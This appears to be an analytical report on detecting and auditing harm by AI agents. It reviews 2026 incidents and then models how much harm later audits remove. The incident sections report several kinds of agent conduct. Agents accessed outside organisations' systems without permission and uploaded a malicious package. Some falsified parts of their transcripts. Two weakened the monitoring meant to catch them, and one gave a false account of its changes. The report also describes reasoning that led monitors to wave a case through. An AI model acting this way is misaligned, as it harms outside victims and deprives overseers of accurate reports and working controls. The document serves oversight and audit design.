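Platforms could raise the attribution score by giving agents a separate type of account, tied to a named operator, and labelling every post from it. Honest operators would probably use these accounts. The stadium firm would not, but the platform could then treat undisclosed automation as a breach in itself, whatever the posts said. Until then, moderators who suspect a group of accounts should save the posts and their times before reporting the accounts, because a ban may remove the only copy that outsiders can see.

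## Finding harm in the logs: what the 2026 incidents showed

Nearly all the AI companies' 2026 incidents happened in tests and training runs, not in products customers were using. Agents working on an assigned problem accessed other organisations' real systems without permission. The companies had usually switched off safeguards found in their released products, and some of the tests told the agents to attack a fictional target. We therefore can't infer from these incidents how often customers' agents do harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks its Claude models to carry out a cyberattack.

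Not every task was about hacking. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a report by the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security, found signs that some OpenAI agents had been looking for health statistics and trade figures, the kind of information customers ask agents for every day.

The incidents are evidence of how long harm can go unnoticed, even in detailed records. The companies had transcripts of the agents' work, including the instructions, chain of thought and tool calls, but still took weeks or months to find most of the harm in them. Few outside auditors will get records this detailed.

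### How long each case went unnoticed

| Case | Date of action | Who noticed | Date found | Date disclosed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agents) | 18 June | OpenAI | August | 10 September, to Australia | 6 to 11 weeks |
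| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July to victims, 30 July to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| Google's case, with three victims | May | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | The same day | 20 October | Less than a day |

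Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and data, is the only victim in the table known to have noticed first. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

An alert on 19 July then led OpenAI's staff to strange activity on its own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among the files the agents had saved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the logins, it learned that Hugging Face already had. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection on the day they compared it.

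Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers other incidents and reports that the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had not detected the activity. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the case only when it searched its own transcripts.

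That search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had found all three cases by the next day. Evidence of the earliest case had existed since April. The delay was almost entirely because nobody had looked, and it was far longer than the median of 14 days before detection in the hacker intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

In the Medicare case, there was a further delay after OpenAI found the access. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays a Financial Times report, says OpenAI first wrote to a public email address on 10 September, and the message took five days to reach Australia's cyber-security officials. They learned of the access almost three months after it happened. A list of security contacts would have saved those five days, but not the weeks that passed before OpenAI wrote.

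Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes Google's case and one that Meta confirmed in August, but gives no discovery date for either. Both occurred in tests involving Irregular, an outside testing firm that had also worked with Anthropic, and both companies blamed a configuration error that left an agent with internet access. When several companies share a supplier, an incident at one is a good reason for the others to search their logs. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which it was allowed internet access.

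### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue.

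A second alert, on 5 July, led them to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

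For staff on call, an alert about hacking is easy to explain away when the test is supposed to involve hacking. After the tool alerted them, they still had to work out whether the activity was part of the test. They needed a list of the test's permitted targets and actions to check it against, and someone with the authority to stop the test.

### More transcripts than people can read

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. After finding the fourth case, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

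People could not have done the second stage. At 15 minutes per flagged transcript, all 9.2 million would take one person 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,200 years of full-time work.

OpenAI has even more data to search, about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and has said the review will take months. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* puts the cost at more than US$500,000 a day and says humans would need millennia to do the work. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

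In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, according to the newsletter thezvi. Many of these may turn out to be harmless or trivial. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed involved routine research, such as reading public web pages.

With a queue that long, the order of review matters. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that it prioritizes cases by the type and severity of their effect on others, and that it is also examining less severe abuse such as spam-like activity. That is sensible, but it requires estimating severity before anyone has read the case properly. ITPro also cites a Reuters report, based on evidence from six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites as message boards, including a school teacher's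 chemistry site.

Even a narrow investigation takes a lot of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on a single week and had to get through more than 1,000 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

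Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day (The Indian Express). OpenAI had originally invited them for two days, and a visit that short would have produced a different report. METR estimates that a full investigation, including of the causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

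### AI reviewers that miss things or believe the agent

Because of the volume, both companies and their outside investigators relied on AI to read the logs. It made two kinds of mistake.

Anthropic used an AI agent to help find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a relevant set of transcripts, including the January case. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The search had included 141,006 transcripts, but that number couldn't show how many were missing.

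The other mistake is to read the right transcript but accept the agent's account. During the Python package case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event. They caught the other cases tested but would have missed this one, because the agent's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real consequences.

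METR had the same trouble with the AI tools it used to analyse OpenAI's agents. Wijk told reporters the main problem was that the analysis was "very credulous". The agents' private vocabulary, in which "poisoned" had a special meaning, also confused the tools. Greenblatt called the AI reviewers a little sloppy and noted that none could read all the data, so each formed an impression from part of it.

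People can also be too quick to believe what a model says about itself. In its July report, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. On 9 September it withdrew the claim about Claude's beliefs, saying it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Closer analysis suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

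Having people check the AI reviewer's flags doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. A reviewer might therefore do better to judge the actions and their results before reading the agent's explanation. But some harmful actions look innocent without their context, so the reviewer would then need to read the whole transcript.

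### When the evidence is missing or false

Asymmetric Security's team spent 48 hours investigating OpenAI's agents using only public data. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the team identified 55 targeted websites, including those of US health and crime agencies, with activity from March to 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

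Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some records had been erased or were inaccessible. Information Age attributes this partly to the agents' use of disposable accounts, which expired after 48 hours along with some of the data. A cofounder of the firm said the agents might have chosen such tools to hide their activity. The investigators could not establish whether the agents intended this or whether it was a side effect of the limits on their internet access.

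Public records aren't enough to determine whether the agents kept to public data, but other records may be. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning logs, and each website's owner may have its own record of what the agents requested. The SEC, one of the 55, has said that no private information was accessed. An outside investigator would need both OpenAI's logs and the owners' records to confirm that for every site.

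OpenAI's logs may also contain errors that the agents introduced. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsification was minor, but it is another reason to check an agent's log against outside records.

Auditors sometimes have the records but no list of which ones to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the blocking and logging of dangerous requests on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. It affected about 133 million exchanges up to April 2026, all of them people's chats rather than agents' actions. The raw transcripts survived, but no reviewer received the exchanges that the filters should have flagged, and the only way to find them was to go back through all the transcripts.

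### How much can two reviewers check?

A hypothetical company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day, and five of them contain a harmful action. An AI reviewer flags four of the five. It also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, about the same share as Anthropic's first scan flagged overall. That makes 200 false alarms and 204 flags in total.

If a person needs 15 minutes to review each flag, a day's 204 flags take 51 staff hours. The company has two reviewers, who can each do six hours of careful reading a day, so they review 48 flags and the other 156 join a queue. If they take the oldest first, after 30 days they will have finished only the first seven days' flags, and the detection delay will be more than three weeks and growing.

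The company could add a second AI filter that removes nine in ten false alarms but also discards one of the four harmful transcripts.

| Per day | One AI reviewer | With a second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged, out of five | 4 | 3 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Staff hours needed | 51 | 5.75 |
| Harmful transcripts that two people find | About 1 | 3 |

The less sensitive system finds three times as much harm because it flags few enough cases for people to read. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its internal agents. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), a second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for people to review.

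The drawback is that two harmful transcripts a day go unread. These are unlikely to be a random selection. If the filters are less likely to flag a transcript when the agent gives a confident explanation, the missed cases will tend to contain one.

The reviewers have about six hours left each day, enough for 24 more transcripts. If they drew these at random from the 9,977 unflagged transcripts, they would find a missed harm about once every 208 days. They would do better to choose transcripts in which an agent deleted files, used a new login or contacted an unfamiliar system, regardless of whether the AI reviewer flagged them.

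The result depends heavily on the assumption that each flag takes 15 minutes to check. Anthropic's incident runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the average flag took two hours to check, checking even the filtered list would take 46 staff hours a day.

### What the companies changed

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. It has since built a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) to detect agents trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal agents. Outside testers must now check that an environment is closed before each evaluation, tell the agent what is off limits and monitor every run as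 it happens.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the company built and tested them knowing what to look for, and the next failure may look different.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the internal model behind most of the activity and restricted access to its files. Its plan includes more monitoring of agents' chains of thought, better alerts and centralised incident response. Centralising the response seems the most relevant to the warnings of June and early July, which reached staff who did not see the whole picture. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It has apologised to Australia.

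Critics object to how much control the companies keep over disclosure. OpenAI gives each affected organisation the facts and lets it decide whether to go public, while publishing anonymised summaries itself. thezvi cites the objection that other incident-reporting systems don't defer to victims like this. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic US representative, wants reporting to be mandatory, because without it he can't know whether the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented. Victims have reasons for privacy, which a regulator could respect by receiving every report and publishing only the totals.

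Outside investigators are getting better access, but the companies still set the terms. OpenAI let METR's team read the logs only in its offices and could redact non-public information, though the team says the redactions it did not mention left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that part is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

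Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff. This investigation is separate from METR's 5 November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

The October cases were an early test of OpenAI's changes, and they occurred during internal coding work rather than an evaluation. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that two agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, and that OpenAI detected each case the same day. In one, the monitor kept running and saving its findings, but the researcher stopped receiving alerts. In the other, the agent gave an account of its changes that OpenAI calls false.

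OpenAI listed no outside victims and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). OpenAI has since strengthened an automatic reviewer so that it can stop work that would disable monitoring.

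## Estimating how much harm a later audit removes

An auditor with perfect records may still arrive too late to do much good. A simple model can estimate how much of a harm a later audit removes. The model is original to this comparison, and nobody has tested it against data. It uses four quantities:

- H is the total harm a failure does if nobody ever finds it.
- p is the chance that somebody finds it.
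- h(D) is the harm already done by time D, when somebody finds the failure and stops it.
- r is the recoverable share of the harm already done.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose an auditor finds the failure at time D. The harm that would have followed, H − h(D), never happens. People also recover r × h(D) of the harm already done. Adding the two gives the harm removed:

H − h(D) + r × h(D) = H − (1 − r) × h(D)

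The auditor finds the failure only with probability p, so the expected harm removed is p times that amount. Dividing by H gives the share of the harm that the audit removes:

**Share removed = p × [1 − (1 − r) × h(D)/H]**

Suppose the retailer's agent would email customer files to the wrong firm for 90 nights if nobody caught it, and each night's file does the same harm. An audit has an 80 per cent chance of finding the mistake after 30 nights, and the retailer can then repair a tenth of the harm already done. The expected share of harm removed is 0.8 × [1 − 0.9 × 1/3], or 56 per cent.

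If the agent had instead sent everything in one email on the first night, all the harm would have been done before the audit, so h(D)/H would be 1 and the share would fall to 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. If the retailer also could recover nothing, the bracket would be 1 − 1 and the share would be zero, even if a complete, signed log raised p to 1.

Records can affect D and r as well as p. Reading the log every morning shortens D, and listing the customers in each file raises r because the retailer knows whom to compensate. The formula holds r fixed, although money usually gets harder to recover with time. It also leaves out the cost of the audit.

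An audit can do more good if the failure would otherwise happen again. Suppose n more failures would follow, each as harmful as the first, and correcting the cause prevents a share c of them. Without an audit, the total harm is (1 + n) × H. Finding the first failure now removes an extra c × n × H, so the share becomes:

**Share removed, with repeats = p × [1 + c × n − (1 − r) × h(D)/H] / (1 + n)**

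If the retailer's agent would otherwise make four more mistakes like the single email, and the correction prevents three of them, the audit removes about 50 per cent of the total harm instead of 8 per cent. This assumes the repeats would come after the audit. If the agent makes them all within the first hour, the correction comes too late to prevent any of them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a 2012 software failure at Knight Capital, whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but its failure shows how much harm unwatched software can do before anyone stops it.

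In late July, Knight installed new code on its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting on the new orders switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the function.

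On 1 August, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. The company lost over $460 million.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

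Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to fail in the same way. So D has to be the time when somebody stops the harm, which can be well after somebody notices it.

For an audit the next day, h(D)/H would have been 1. Even with p at 1, that audit would have removed none of the first loss if Knight could recover nothing from the trades. Acting on the emails before 9:30 would have prevented the whole loss. Stopping the router after five minutes would have prevented about 89 per cent of it, assuming the loss grew evenly at roughly $10 million a minute. That assumption is crude because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

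The SEC published its order more than 14 months later. It traces the failure to one server, one missed installation and a change made seven years earlier. This excellent reconstruction is useful almost entirely for preventing repeats.

Knight had already missed one opportunity of that kind. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that the firm did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. In the model, c was high for another accident with test data and close to zero for the router failure, which cost about 60 times as much.

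### One failure in each domain

The next table applies the first formula to one invented failure in each of the five domains. It assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate while the failure lasts, and that the failure ends when it is found.

| Domain | Failure | Found | p | h(D)/H | r | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | An agent leaves billing files open to the internet for a year | After 1 month | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 | 55% |
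| Ad auctions | An agent buys ads on a junk website throughout a 12-month campaign | After 3 months | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 54% |
| Securities trading | An agent buys shares at bad prices for an hour | The next day | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Private negotiations | An invented rival applicant adds $100 a month to a 12-month lease | After 6 months | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Social feeds | An agent's 20 accounts pose as residents for six weeks before a referendum | After the vote | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

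The values of p and r are guesses, but not arbitrary. The chance of detection is highest in trading because regulators can look up every order. It is lowest for the tenant, who has no reason to suspect that the other applicant was invented. She could get back most of the rent she overpaid, but advertisers rarely get refunds for ads shown on junk websites. Nobody can take back a copied file or rerun a campaign after the vote.

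Securities trading has the best records of the five domains but ranks only third in harm removed, because the full loss has occurred before anyone reviews the records. The difference between infrastructure and ad auctions is too small to be meaningful.

Changing the timing affects the order most. The next table keeps each domain's p and r and changes only how much of the harm has already happened when somebody finds the failure.

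| Domain | As assumed above | A tenth of the harm done | All the harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 55% | 54% | 0% |
| Ad auctions | 54% | 64% | 7% |
| Securities trading | 10% | 86% | 10% |
| Private negotiations | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| Social feeds | 0% | 45% | 0% |

Trading moves from third place to first if an auditor finds the failure early. That could happen with a slow failure, such as an agent that pays slightly too much for every purchase over a year. A slow failure is also harder to spot, but even with p at 0.5 the audit would remove nearly half the harm. The exposed files move down if a criminal copies them on the first day, because most of the harm may be done by the time the company closes the access a month later.

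Timing hardly matters for the tenant, because she can recover most of the money whenever she finds out. The share of harm removed depends mainly on p. Increasing p from 0.1 to 0.8 would raise that share from 9 to 72 per cent, higher than in any other domain in the first table. That would require auditing far more than a small random sample of sealed records.

The recoverable share, r, matters most when the harm is already done. If the exchange could reverse nine-tenths of the bad trades, the audit would remove 86 per cent of the trading loss. For the exposed files, raising r from 0 to 0.5 would add less than three percentage points to the share of harm removed, because so little of the harm has happened after a month.

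The money an audit can be expected to save is the percentage of harm it removes multiplied by the exposure, which includes how often such failures happen. If the trading agent lost $1 million, removing 9.5 per cent of the loss would save $95,000. The tenant's expected saving is $108 out of $1,200. Decisions about where to spend an audit budget should therefore use the expected saving rather than the percentage alone.

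### Do audits deter people?

The formula starts with a failure that has already happened, so it leaves out deterrence. Field studies of road building, local government and income tax are better evidence on deterrence than analogy.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Before construction began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the chance of the central government's audit agency auditing their project had risen from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials caught stealing faced public shame even though prosecutions were rare.

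Olken measured missing money independently of the villages' accounts and the auditors. Engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost without theft. He compared each road's estimated cost with the spending its officials had reported.

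In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with one. The evidence for this difference is fairly strong but not conclusive (p-value 0.058). When Olken included related works such as culverts, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points and the evidence was stronger (p-value 0.034).

The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and those they visited only afterwards. The auditors could not have corrected anything in the second group before the engineers took their measurements.

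Nearly a fifth of the project money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of these villages, but most findings were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have proved theft. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. A firm that expects an audit of its agents' emails might likewise move the riskier work to a channel that nobody audits.

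Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) measured whether the effect of these audits lasts by comparing municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Because a lottery chose both groups, a difference between them is likely to be an effect of the earlier audit.

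Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. An additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent where local media could spread the news. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 per cent of the reduction in previously audited municipalities, though this figure depends on their model of how mayors and voters behave.

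They found no evidence that audits reduced mismanagement, which included badly completed documents and improperly stored medical equipment. Many agent failures look more like mismanagement than theft. For example, nobody at the retailer gained anything by sending customer files to the wrong firm. Audits may therefore do little to deter such failures.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) suggests that who makes the record can matter more than the threat of an audit. The study used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

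People evaded almost no tax on income that an employer, a bank or another third party had reported to the authorities. They evaded tax on around 40 per cent of the income for which the authorities relied on taxpayers' own reports. Past audits and threatening letters made people report more of this second kind of income, but had no effect on the first kind, where there was little evasion to deter.

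Kleven and colleagues' result supports using domain-side records. A trading firm has little to gain from hiding an order that its broker and the exchange will both report. But the Danish reports worked because the tax authority could compare them with tax returns automatically. Records held by five advertising companies, with no shared identifier, would not have the same effect. Also, a trade can be harmful even if the firm reports it accurately.

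Deterrence could add a modest amount to the estimates from the formula. If the prospect of audits cut agent failures by 8 per cent, the size of the effect on corruption in Brazil, the share of expected harm removed would rise from about 10 to 17 per cent in the trading example and from zero to 8 per cent for the social accounts. Nobody knows whether the Brazilian figure applies to firms that run agents.

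### Could the threat of an audit deter an agent?

The mayors and village officials in these studies could lose money, an election or their reputation. The people who run agents have similar things to lose, and they decide what their agents may do, so the studies are relevant to them despite the different setting.

An agent's position is different. For the threat of an audit to deter the agent itself, several things would have to be true:

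- The agent has information about the audit when it chooses what to do, from its instructions or its training.
- A bad finding leads to something that counts against the goal the agent is pursuing. A fine for the operator may not.
- The prospect of a later penalty affects what the agent does now, even if its task will be over by then and the operator may have replaced it with a new model.
- Following the rule is easier for the agent than defeating the audit, for example by weakening the monitoring as two of OpenAI's agents did.

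A developer might use audit findings to retrain a model so that it stops sending files to unapproved firms. This can work without deterrence because it corrects the cause. The harm estimate already includes this benefit under repeats.

An experiment like Olken's could test deterrence directly. Researchers would tell a random half of a group of agents that an auditor will read their logs, then compare the two halves using records the agents can't change. The notice might also work by reminding the agents of a rule, so a third group that received the reminder without any mention of an audit would help separate the two effects.

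### Can an audit trail create false confidence?

Critics can argue that audit trails make firms careless. A manager who is reassured that the system logs everything may give an agent wider permissions or put off building a control that would stop it, even though the log doesn't make the agent any safer.

Knight is an example of misplaced reassurance, though the reassurance came from reviews and monitoring screens rather than a log. In 2011 its staff assessed its controls against a new SEC rule and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

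Knight's main risk-monitoring tool had similar weaknesses. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it could not stop an order. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account that accumulated the positions on 1 August had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC's findings show that a firm can monitor, review and certify a system without asking whether anything could stop it, though they don't prove that Knight would have built better controls without the reviews.

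The model gives a rough estimate of how much carelessness would cancel out an audit's benefit. If an audit removes a share s of the harm, the firm is worse off overall once its exposure grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − s). False confidence is therefore more dangerous when the audit removes less of the harm. In the trading example, s is 9.5 per cent, so an increase in exposure of just over 10 per cent is enough. In the advertising example, exposure would have to more than double.

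Defenders of audit trails can reply that without them it is much harder to establish liability, insure against a failure or correct it. Knight again gives some support, because it would have been much harder to show what the firm had failed to do without records of the code, the emails and the orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls, including automatic limits on trading.

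Insurers also need records, both to set prices by estimating how often agents fail and what each failure costs, and to establish what happened before paying a claim. They could charge more for agents without automatic limits, which would counteract the false confidence. But insurance and liability mostly move a loss from one party to another, so compensation raises r for the victim while much of the harm to society remains.

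The reply is a convincing reason to keep audit trails, but it doesn't answer the objection when a firm uses them as a substitute for controls. A board that is told the firm logs everything should ask what would stop the agent when nobody is watching, and when someone last tested that control.

### When only real-time limits help

A later audit can do almost nothing for the victims of a harm that is both fast and irreversible. If the failure is also a one-off, the audit has no repeats to prevent. Deterrence may have made the failure less likely, but once the agent has started, only a real-time limit can reduce the harm.

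Whether a harm is too fast for a later audit to limit depends on how long detection takes. Knight's staff needed more than 45 minutes to find the fault, and by then the harm was done. A six-week political campaign would also end before an audit could begin if researchers needed five months to get the platform's data. Delays of weeks or months were common in the 2026 incidents at AI companies, so many harms that seem slow would be over before an auditor could examine them.

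Knight lacked some fairly simple controls. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

The same approach works for other agents. A cloud agent's login can lack permission to delete backups, and an advertising platform can refuse to spend more than the daily budget. A tenant's agent can have a maximum rent that it cannot change. These limits don't depend on recognising bad intentions or reading a chain of thought. But they won't stop a harmful action within the limit, such as agreeing to $1,950 in rent because of an invented applicant when the maximum is $2,000.

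When a strict limit would block too much useful work, the operator can sometimes slow the action down or make it reversible. If a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, they can be recovered during that time, provided the agent can't permanently delete them sooner. If the retailer held files for new recipients until nine the next morning, an employee who read the log at half past eight could still cancel the email.
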